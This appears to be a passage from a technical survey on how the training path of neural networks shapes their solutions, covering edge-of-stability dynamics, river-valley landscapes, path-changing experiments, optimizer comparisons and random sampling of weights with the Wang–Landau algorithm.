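The gradient of A is zero exactly when one step of gradient descent leads from w to w′ and the next leads back. Either w and w′ are the same stationary point of the loss, or gradient descent alternates between them forever. So one can study the edge of stability through the stationary points of A, which has twice as many variables as the loss and depends on the step size. Regis and Chewi also corrected the error at the onset in their original Rod Flow and extended both models to momentum and Adam. In their experiments, the flows tracked the weights from the stable phase into the edge of stability.

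The limit itself turns out to be less exact than the early plots suggested. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimizers, each at five step sizes. They divided the observed plateau by the predicted limit:

| Optimizer | Plateau divided by predicted limit |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, five step sizes | 0.90, 1.13, 1.25, 1.48, 1.62 |
| Gradient descent with standard momentum, overall median | 0.95 |
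| Adam, overall median | 0.96 |
| AdaGrad, highest value | 21.07 |

For plain gradient descent, the gap grew with the step size. Lee and Lee argue that the usual formula fails because it uses the curvature in the sharpest direction, although the optimizer may move mostly in other directions. They propose measuring the curvature along the actual step and dividing the loss it adds by the decrease that the slope alone would give. The median of this ratio had an upper bound near 1 for every optimizer. A step lowers the loss exactly when the ratio is below 1, so a median below 1 means that most steps lowered the loss, as one would expect of any training run that works.

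### The initial rise and the effect of noise

All these models assume progressive sharpening. The valley example includes the term −εy to produce it. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why it occurs, and self-stabilization explains only why it stops.

In the two-weight network, the sharpness rises from 0.81 to 2.00 on the path from (0.5, 0.4), because the weights have to grow to fit the example. It falls from 11 to 2 on the path from (2, 2), where the weights have to shrink. Starting with small weights may therefore be part of the reason sharpness rises, but it doesn't explain a rise of more than 300-fold in a VGG network. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider and shallower networks and on easier tasks. The effect of width fits the theory of lazy training, in which the curvature hardly changes. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops again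 at the end of training, as the margins grow and the loss flattens.

Most practical training uses small random batches, and the sharpness then does not level off at 2/η or any other fixed value. Jastrzębski and colleagues found in 2019 that larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. In 2024 Andreyev and Beneventano proposed an "edge of stochastic stability", at which the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient settles near 2/η. Nobody has yet shown that central flow or its successors hold for ordinary small-batch training.

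### Training that ends away from stationary points

In the valley example, a run can alternate forever between x = 0.14 and x = −0.14. The loss is the same at both points, so a plot of it would be flat, but the gradient has a length of 0.94 at each. A constant loss therefore doesn't prove that training has reached a stationary point.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, found the same combination in large networks. They trained ResNet101, an image classifier, for 90 passes through ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The step size started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 passes. Within each stage the loss levelled off, while the length of the gradient stayed roughly the same. They then tested several simple explanations:

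| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The steps were too large | Constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 | Smaller steps gave larger gradients |
| Training was too short | 300 passes with a step size of 0.01 | The gradient didn't shrink |
| ReLUs make the loss non-smooth | A language model, Transformer-XL, which they treat as smooth | The gradient stayed well above zero |
| Sampling error inflated the estimate | Larger and larger samples of images | The estimate fell from 2.68 but levelled off at 0.70 |

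On CIFAR-10 the gradient did go to zero, because the network fitted its training images almost perfectly. When the loss on every example approaches zero, so does the gradient. The finding therefore applies to networks that can't fit all their data, which include language models trained on huge collections of text. For such networks, a theorem about the stationary points that gradient descent converges to may not apply to the weights people use.

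Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at the long-run distribution of the weights instead. In the valley example, the run spends half its time at each of two points. Each step moves the weights from one point to the other but leaves this distribution unchanged. Mathematicians call such a distribution an invariant measure.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for networks trained with weight decay from suitably bounded starting weights, the average change in the loss per step goes to zero. This result is modest because the changes add up to the difference between the final and initial loss, so their average has to shrink if the loss stays bounded. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay in a bounded region. The theorem doesn't establish how low the loss gets or guarantee that its long-run average settles, and they cite a system in which such averages never do.

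Their approach also gives a rough idea of why noise lowers the curvature. Let G² be the average squared length of the small-batch gradient and c the curvature along the steps. If c is roughly constant, a step changes the loss on average by

−η |∇L|² + η²cG² / 2

Once the loss has levelled off, this change is zero, so c = (2/η) × |∇L|² / G². With exact gradients, G² equals |∇L|² and c is 2/η, as at the edge of stability. Noise makes G² larger and c smaller. Zhang and colleagues use a similar relation, which they call heuristic, and their measurements only partly agree with it.

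A network's performance can stay steady while its weights keep changing. In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) trained four VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts with a constant step size. The weights moved through different regions, but the test accuracies all ended up fluctuating within the same narrow range. They proved that the average test error stays close to the average training error if replacing one training example barely changes the long-run average loss. This links generalization to how a network trains, even if its weights never converge. The proof assumes that the long-run averages don't depend on the starting weights, which four similar runs support but can't prove.

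### The river valley

When engineers reduce the step size late in training, the loss often drops sharply. In 2024 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues explained this drop in language models by comparing the landscape to a steep valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. With large steps, the weights bounce between the hillsides but travel quickly along the river. Their progress along the river becomes visible in the loss only when smaller steps let them settle towards the floor.

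Larger steps speed up travel along the river but add loss by bouncing across the valley. Suppose the hillside is a bowl and the gradient noise across the valley has variance v. If the bowl's curvature is small compared with the limit 2/η, the bouncing adds about ηv/4 to the average loss. Travel along a river of slope r lowers the loss by ηr² per step. Cutting the step size η to a tenth soon removes 90% of the extra loss, but it also makes travel along the river ten times slower. It is therefore better to keep the steps large for most of the run and shrink them only at the end.

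The warmup-stable-decay schedule follows this pattern, which Wen and colleagues set out to explain. They also showed that a river valley can arise when a model learns a simple artificial language in which some words are easier to predict than others. They used their theory to develop a variant of the schedule that continues training from weights saved after a decay phase. This variant produced better intermediate models than the schedules they compared it with, in tests on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

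The drop in the loss is weak evidence for a river valley by itself, because smaller steps also reduce the bouncing in an ordinary bowl. But prolonging the phase with large steps leads to a lower loss after the decay in a river valley, whereas in a bowl it stops helping once the bouncing has reached its steady level.

Later work has mostly supported the picture. In 2025, Dremov and colleagues plotted the loss around language models during the decay phase and found shapes consistent with a river valley, though such plots show only a few directions out of millions. That year, Song and colleagues reported that Schedule-Free AdamW, an optimizer that averages weights during training, follows the river without a decay phase. Berthier's valley is closely related mathematically, but its bouncing comes from the step size alone, while in language models batch noise also contributes.

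### The shape of the path

If training mostly moves along a gently sloping floor, its overall path might be fairly straight even though single steps go back and forth. Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, measured this by treating each saved set of weights as an arrow from the origin. They computed the cosine of the angle between every pair of arrows and took the average, which is 1 if all the arrows point the same way. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the results were:

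| Training | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.764 |
| Without momentum | 0.901 |
| Without weight decay | 0.931 |
| Without either | 0.979 |

The direction of the weights changed mainly in the first 30 of 90 passes. After that, each pass's change in the weights usually formed an angle of more than 90 degrees with the previous one, so the path often doubled back, but these changes were too small to alter the overall direction much. In the Pythia language models, the average cosine rose with model size, from 0.678 to 0.815 across three examples.

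A high average doesn't necessarily mean the path is straight. If the starting weights are large compared with the distance travelled, all the arrows point in nearly the same direction whatever route the run takes. Singh and colleagues prove that in very wide networks the trained weights stay aligned with the starting ones, even when the network learns new features. The trend in the Pythia models may therefore reflect their width.

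Another experiment tested whether a settled direction means that most of the weights have finished learning. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes, training only the 1,376 weights of the normalization layers from the start gave an accuracy of 54.8%, against 91.2% for the full network. Freezing the other weights after about 40 passes instead brought the accuracy within 2 points of the full network's. On ImageNet, freezing at pass 30, when the direction had already settled, still lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so the remaining small movements evidently mattered there.

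Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues, in *No Wrong Turns*, tested whether each training step points towards the final weights. They trained a network once to find these weights, then repeated the identical run and compared the downhill direction at each step, computed from a small batch, with the direction to the final weights. The cosine between the two was almost always positive, for image classifiers and for a language model, but it was tiny. On CIFAR-10 it mostly lay between 0.0075 and 0.02, an angle of more than 88 degrees. At a cosine of 0.01, halving the remaining distance would take about 14,000 steps, even with ideal step sizes.

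The positive sign is partly a product of the method, because the final weights are the sum of the steps that led to them. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that a random walk in many dimensions has the same property. With n steps left, the cosine between the walk's next step and the direction to its end point is about 1/√n. When 10,000 steps remain, this is 0.01, which is within the range they measured. But the random walk's cosine rises steadily as the end approaches, while the network's stayed nearly constant for most of training. They also found frequent negative values on two artificial losses, so the method doesn't always produce a positive result.

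## Experiments that change the path and compare the results

To find out where a training run would have ended if it had taken a different path, researchers train a network more than once on the same data, change something about the course of training, and compare the results. Neither a recording of a single run nor measurements of its final weights can show this.

The linear model trained on one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 2, shows how such an experiment works. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.4, 0.8). From (10, −5), where the model's output is also 0, it ends at (10.4, −4.2). Both solutions have zero loss, but for the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 10.4. The runs share their data, model, loss and training method, so the starting point must have caused the difference. If one run had stopped at a higher loss, its predictions might have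 differed only because its training was incomplete. With real networks, researchers often use a looser standard and compare runs that classify every training example correctly.

### Bad solutions near a good path

If all zero-loss solutions of a network predicted equally well, the path could not affect generalization. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, ruled this out by constructing bad solutions. They "poisoned" the loss with extra examples:

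(1 − β) × (average of −log p on the training examples) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) on the extra examples)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the right class, and β sets the influence of the extra examples. The second term is small only if the network gets the extra examples wrong. A large network can bring both terms close to zero, and its loss on the original training set is then also close to zero.

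One experiment began by training a network normally on a small two-class problem and saving its weights after every tenth pass through the data. Training then continued from each saved point with the poisoned loss. All the resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was below 53%, compared with 98.5% for the normal run and 50% for guessing. The bad solutions appeared close to the normal path in a plot, but the plot reduced the weights to two dimensions, which can distort distances.

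The method also worked on a ResNet-18 that classified photographs of house numbers. Normal and poisoned training used the same starting weights and settings, and both reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% after normal training and 28.2% after poisoned training.

Bad solutions therefore exist, but the poisoned loss pushes the network towards wrong answers, which ordinary training never does. Huang and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 13 different methods, two of which don't use gradients, and it generalized reasonably well every time. They concluded that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimizer, because good solutions take up far more of the weight space than bad ones.

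### Starting from wrong labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, reached bad solutions with the ordinary loss. They made copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out, gave each copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorized these labels. They then trained it from those weights on the original images with the correct labels. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18 networks that all classified at least 99.99% of the training images correctly.

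| Added to plain stochastic gradient descent | Random start | Wrong-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation (random crops and flips) | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight decay and augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The first row is good evidence that the path can matter, since the two networks differed only in their starting weights and ended up almost 29 points apart. But the other rows suggest that standard training methods largely remove this dependence on the starting weights.

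Some experiments change the path by changing the loss landscape. If we add a small penalty on the squared weights to the linear model's loss, the runs from (0, 0) and (10, −5) both end close to (0.4, 0.8), because the new loss has only one minimum. Data augmentation also changes the loss, because it changes the training examples.

Momentum doesn't change the loss or its stationary points, but on its own it brought the two starts within 0.2 points of each other. A different path across the same landscape therefore almost undid the damage. This may be because standard momentum makes steps about ten times longer when the gradient keeps its direction, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

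They also measured how far the weights moved from the wrong-label start, divided by the length of the final weight vector. This ratio was 0.21 for plain training and 12.4 with all three additions. They interpret the larger ratio as an escape from the bad region. But a ratio of 12.4 is possible only if the weight vector shrank to less than a tenth of its original length, so much of this movement was shrinkage.

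Nobody would choose such a start in practice, and Liu and colleagues note that runs from independent random starts tend to generalize equally well. Their experiment shows that plain training can fail to find a good solution, but it doesn't show that this is a risk in ordinary runs.

### Early deficits

A less extreme way to change the start of training is to show the network blurred images for a while. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images that they had blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a varying number of passes through the data, they switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more passes, so every network saw as many sharp images as one that had never seen blurred ones. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error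 was up to three times as high.

They call this a critical learning period, after the stages of early life when poor vision can permanently harm an animal's sight. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 passes but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around pass 30, and little or none when it began late in training.

The shrinking step size doesn't fully explain why the damage from blurring lasts. The step size fell by 3% with every pass, so after 100 blurred passes it was about 5% of its initial value, perhaps too small to repair the damage. But critical periods also appeared when the step size stayed constant, and networks recovered almost completely when Achille and colleagues turned the images upside down or shuffled the labels instead of blurring. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, so the damage isn't just due to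 lost training time. The network seems to learn something from blurred images that it later fails to unlearn.

It is less clear how to explain the effect of the blur in terms of the landscape. Achille and colleagues doubt that the blur moves the network towards a bad attractor, because a run would then either get trapped or escape completely, whereas accuracy fell smoothly with the length of the blur. They measured how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's predictions, a quantity related to curvature. This sensitivity rose and then fell in normal training, and blur did the most harm around the peak. They suggest that training passes through narrow, highly curved regions early on and can't easily go back. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, whereas the effect of the blur itself was tested by experiment. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear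 Networks* (2023) reports the same effect in networks without nonlinearities, so it doesn't depend on ReLUs.

### When the outcome is settled

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when in training chance stops affecting where a run ends. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and augmentation. They counted the copies as having reached the same region if error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between their final weights.

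When the copies were made at the very start of training, only a small network for handwritten digits passed this test. For the larger networks, the error in the middle of the line was as high as for random guessing. Copies of these networks made later did reach the same region, as measured by test error. This happened after 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, both on CIFAR-10, and after 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50, both on ImageNet. Measured by training error, copies of ResNet-50 had to be made later still to reach the same region, and copies of Inception-v3 didn't reach it from any of the points tested.

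Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments but trained every copy for the full number of steps, and the results were indistinguishable. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested directly whether the shared early phase matters. Networks that branched at the same time and saw the same data afterwards, but had different early training, did not reach the same region.

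Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny changes to the weights at the start of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on.

The two-weight network behaves similarly. Near the saddle at the origin, a small nudge can determine whether a run ends on the positive or the negative branch of ab = 1. Once both weights are clearly positive, a nudge of the same size does not change the branch. But networks on either branch compute the same function, so an early nudge can change the final weights without changing the final predictions.

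Something close to this may happen in image classifiers. The test accuracy of Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 varied by only about 0.1 points between random starts, although even copies with the same start ended in separate regions. Networks in the same region can also differ in which examples they get right. Yunis trained many copies from a shared early phase and found that mixtures of their final weights usually had a lower loss than the copies. Yet when the copies didn't fit the training set perfectly, they all got the same answer right on far fewer examples than a typical copy got right.

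### What chance decides

Models with similar test scores can also differ greatly. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a new final layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

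The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences that require attention to grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19% (guessing would give 50%). Chance made less difference on similar pairs with a passive verb, where no copy scored above 4%.

Juneja and colleagues later found that these networks fall into groups separated by loss barriers. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting the networks by their scores on the difficult sentences gives almost the same groups.

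The choice of test examples can't explain a range from 0% to 66%, but it may explain small differences between runs, because a finite test set happens to suit some networks better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes an experiment with 1,000 copies of the smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on another task. Their error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for unlimited test examples was only 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation did not come from the choice of test examples.

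McCoy and colleagues changed only things that also vary in ordinary practice, so their result is hard to dismiss as artificial. Because they varied the final layer and the data order together, we don't know which mattered more. They attribute the variation to many local minima that are equally attractive to training, but they didn't examine the loss landscape.

### Training without noise

Many researchers have credited the noise of small batches with leading training to good solutions. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to match ordinary training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while computing every gradient from all 50,000 training images. They changed the method in stages:

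| Training | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 images | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise standard | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

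The gradient penalty comes from a mathematical analysis of small-batch training, which found that its average effect is roughly to minimize

L + (η/4) × (average of |∇L_B|² over the batches B)

where L_B is the loss on one batch. Geiping and colleagues added this penalty explicitly, using fixed blocks of images. As a control they also added it to ordinary small-batch training, where accuracy went only from 95.70% to 95.81%, a difference within the variation between runs. So the penalty doesn't simply improve any kind of training. It supplies something that full-batch training lacked.

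These runs still used random crops and flips. To remove that noise too, the researchers made ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and small-batch training on the same copies reached 95.20%.

Noise is therefore not necessary for good generalization on this task. Most of the original 20-point gap arose because the full-batch runs failed to reach a low loss, and had little to do with which zero-loss solution training prefers. With the limit on the gradient, their training loss became similar to that of small-batch training, and the gap shrank to just under 2 points. The penalty then closed the remaining gap by changing the loss. The experiment doesn't show that the path is irrelevant, because one can describe the same effect as either a property of small-batch paths or an extra term in the landscape.

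### Optimizers at equal loss

Changing the optimizer changes the path but not the loss function, though the runs often end at different losses. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) compares Muon with stochastic gradient descent on a language model with 1.34 billion weights. The loss on held-out text was 3.22 with Muon and 6.22 with gradient descent, so the model trained with gradient descent had not finished learning. The comparison was fairer for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, where both optimizers reached almost the same loss and an accuracy of about 91.5%.

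The same problem affects *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026), which reports that L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature, finds sharper and more isolated solutions than stochastic gradient descent. The contrast was greatest when L-BFGS reached a much lower loss, so the lower loss may explain part of the contrast.

One remedy is to stop every run at the same loss. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) does this in experiments on handwritten digits, with a target loss of 10⁻⁸. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that, for simplified versions of the optimizers at equal loss, Muon's margin is larger than Adam's, and also larger than gradient descent's when the loss is above a certain threshold.

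Networks trained with different optimizers can learn different functions even when their test losses are equal. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds that, for noisy financial data, the optimizer determines which of many almost equally good functions a network learns, although the test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, designed tasks to reveal such differences. In one, a linear network has seven input channels and seven output channels that share a hidden layer. Each input channel has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the right output depends only on the number. The network trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairs of channels. Stochastic gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon both fitted these pairs perfectly, but only gradient descent gave the right outputs for the other 35.

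In another task, a small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When tested on steps of −2, the version trained with gradient descent did nearly as well as it did on steps of 2, but the version trained with Muon did badly.

Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to the path that training takes. Muon gives every direction in a weight matrix an update of roughly equal size, so it learns all the components of a task together, whereas gradient descent from small weights learns them one at a time, moving from saddle to saddle. Muon is faster, but it can fit each case separately before it finds the structure the cases share. They also tried to restore the missing order. Presenting the training data in stages didn't help Muon, but imposing an order on how the weights were learned did. This is more direct evidence than the comparison of optimizers,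 because switching optimizers changes everything about the path at once.

The better path depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position revealed the correct label, then tested them on digits without it. When the pixel was faint during training, gradient descent did better than Muon because it learned the shape of the digit first. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

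## Random sampling of weights as a test of whether the path matters

The experiments in the previous section compared different training paths, whereas random sampling finds networks that fit the training data without following a path. In this procedure, known as guess and check, researchers draw all the weights of a network at random, keep the network only if it classifies every training example correctly, and repeat until they have enough such networks. They then compare the test accuracy of these networks with that of trained networks.

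Random sampling of weights tests the volume hypothesis, the claim that solutions that generalize well fill most of the zero-loss region of weight space. If the claim is true, training that reaches a low loss will probably find a good solution whatever path it takes. When random solutions predict well, the reason is the architecture, which determines how much of the weight space each function takes up. Any further improvement in trained networks comes from the optimizer and its starting weights.

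A linear classifier with two weights can show both effects. It labels an input by the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so only the direction of the weights matters. Suppose the correct labels also come from a randomly chosen direction, and all inputs have the same length and are equally likely to point anywhere. After one training example, the directions that fit it span 180 degrees. A direction picked at random from this range is on average 60 degrees from the correct one and mislabels a third of new inputs. Gradient descent from zero on the logistic loss ends in the middle of the range, at the maximum-margin direction, which is on average 45 degrees off and mislabels a quarter of new inputs.

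With enough examples to narrow the range to 18 degrees, the average error is 3.3% for random sampling and 2.5% for gradient descent. Almost any solution is now good, as the volume hypothesis requires, but gradient descent still makes about a quarter fewer mistakes.

### Why random solutions can generalize

A counting argument explains how a network with far more weights than examples could generalize without help from training. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace the argument to two 2024 papers, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues.

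Let p be the chance that a randomly drawn network labels every possible input correctly. Such a network fits any training set, so at least a fraction p of the weight space fits. Now take a network that mislabels more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it fits n independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over training sets, the share of such bad networks among those that fit is therefore at most

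(1 − ε)ⁿ / p

If p is one in a million, then with 200 examples fewer than one in a thousand of the random solutions have an error above 10%. If p is one in a trillion, the same guarantee takes about 330 examples. The number of weights affects this guarantee only through p, which can be fairly large for a simple function because many weight settings compute it. For instance, if a target needs only a few hidden units, the weights of the other units can vary as long as their effects stay small or cancel.

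Nobody knows p for a task like recognizing photographs, and it may be far too small for the guarantee to be useful. Pakman and colleagues regard the preference for simple functions as the real explanation and the volume hypothesis as a consequence of it. They also point out that whether a solution generalizes depends on the new data, so the training set alone can't determine which regions of weight space contain solutions that generalize.

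In Bayesian terms, each function's prior probability is the share of random starting weights that compute it. Ruling out the functions that don't fit the training data and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives the posterior, and drawing a function from it is the same as guess and check. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, cite evidence from Mingard and colleagues (2021) that stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately like such a sampler. If it does, training finds each function about as often as guessing would. But Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation behind this result requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

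### Guess and check on real images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) that randomly drawn weights, if they fit the training images, reached a test accuracy comparable to that of weights found by stochastic gradient descent. The researchers used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to tell apart two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. The network was large enough to fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so good test accuracy wasn't inevitable.

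Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks only within the same narrow range of normalized loss. To normalize the loss, they rescaled each layer to a standard size before computing it, since larger weights alone can lower a correct classifier's loss. In slides about the work, they say that without this grouping gradient descent would do much better, because most random solutions have a higher loss.

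Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and concluded that the trained networks had been at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs. Once every training image is on the right side of the boundary, the loss is already tiny and so is the gradient, so training practically stops while the margins are still small. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

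| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Standard, smaller scale | 96.3% |

The scale of the starting weights made no difference to guessing, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change its classifications. The extra 13 points for gradient descent come from the starting scale and the training method together, so attributing them to a bias of the optimizer alone is slightly imprecise.

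Another test started gradient descent from random solutions that already fitted the training images. Gradient descent nearly always improved their test accuracy, and the final networks were about as good as those from ordinary starts. It therefore moved towards better solutions even when it began in a typical part of the zero-error region. This contradicts the volume hypothesis for these tasks, at least with so few examples.

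Peleg and Hein also used the two methods to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimizer's. They attribute the effect of a change to the network to the architecture if it appears in both random and trained solutions, and to the optimizer if it appears only in trained ones. Making the networks wider improved the trained solutions but left the random ones about the same, and it didn't change the chance that a random network fits the data. Making them deeper worsened the random solutions, and the trained ones either worsened or stayed the same. On this evidence, the benefit of width comes from the optimizer and the harm from depth comes from the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

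Chiang and colleagues had found that random solutions improve with width. Peleg and Hein traced their disagreement with this finding to the loss normalization, which divides the output by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. That product isn't comparable between networks of different widths. When they instead divided by the fastest rate at which the output changed with the input, measured on the training and test images, random solutions within a fixed range of this loss got worse with width. Their main results avoid the problem by using test accuracy over all the networks that fit the training data.

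### Larger training sets

Guess and check can't go much beyond 32 examples. A function that labels images by coin flips has about a one in 4 billion chance of fitting 32 of them, and with ten classes and 600 images the chance is one in 10⁶⁰⁰. Random networks don't behave exactly like coin flips, but the number of guesses needed rises steeply for them too.

Physicists have the same difficulty when they want to count the states of a material that have a given energy and those states are extremely rare. Their methods estimate the density of states, meaning the relative number or volume of states at each energy, without relying on chance to find the rare ones. For a neural network, the training loss or accuracy takes the place of the energy, and the logarithm of the volume is called the entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied this approach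 to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. The typical low-loss solutions had very high test accuracy, which rose with the depth of the network.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended it to four tasks. They used molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as the positions of moving particles, to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common solutions generally predicted at least as well as those from stochastic gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the hidden layers had 1,000 units. That fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps trained networks more than random ones.

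These results, published in a journal in 2026, seemed to contradict Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, and measured the density of states for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images.

### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Pakman and colleagues allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1, so that a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives a number of settings with almost 23,000 digits. They wanted to find g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates it, up to a constant factor, by a random walk through the settings:

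1. Set every g(A, Q) to 1, set a visit counter for each pair of accuracies to zero, and set a factor f to 2.718.
2. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Move to the new setting with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay at the old one.
4. Multiply g by f at the current accuracies and add one to their counter.
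5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the counters are nearly equal, for example until the lowest is at least 80% of the average. Then reset the counters and replace f with its square root.
6. Stop when f is so close to 1 that further updates barely matter, which here took 17 reductions.

Suppose 1,000 settings have a test accuracy of 70% and only one has 90%, all with the same training accuracy. An ordinary random walk would visit the first group 1,000 times as often. Here, each visit to a group raises its g, which makes the walk less likely to enter that group again. The visits even out only when g is 1,000 times larger for the first group, which matches the ratio of the group sizes.

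To make even this method practical, Pakman and colleagues covered only settings with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a window of about 10 percentage points around the most common value. They divided the accuracies into overlapping ranges, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks exchange settings. The longest run took 645 hours.

### What the counts showed

Among the settings that fit every training image, the density falls off so steeply around its peak that a random solution would almost certainly have close to the peak test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues compared this value with the accuracy of networks trained by a gradient method for binary weights. They used three convolutional networks, a base model, a deeper one and a wider one, to classify digits from MNIST and clothing from Fashion-MNIST into ten classes. The base model had these test accuracies:

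| Dataset | Training images | Random solutions | Gradient descent, full batch | Gradient descent, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, full-batch gradient descent's lead fell from 30.2 points at 30 images to 13.5 at 600. The lead also shrank over this range for the other two networks and on the other dataset. The peak of the density narrowed with more data, which shows that random solutions became more alike. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as the amount of data grows.

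But gradient descent was still ahead in every case, and the gap didn't shrink steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST, full-batch training's lead rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Small-batch training's lead grew from 300 to 600 images in three of the six combinations of network and dataset.

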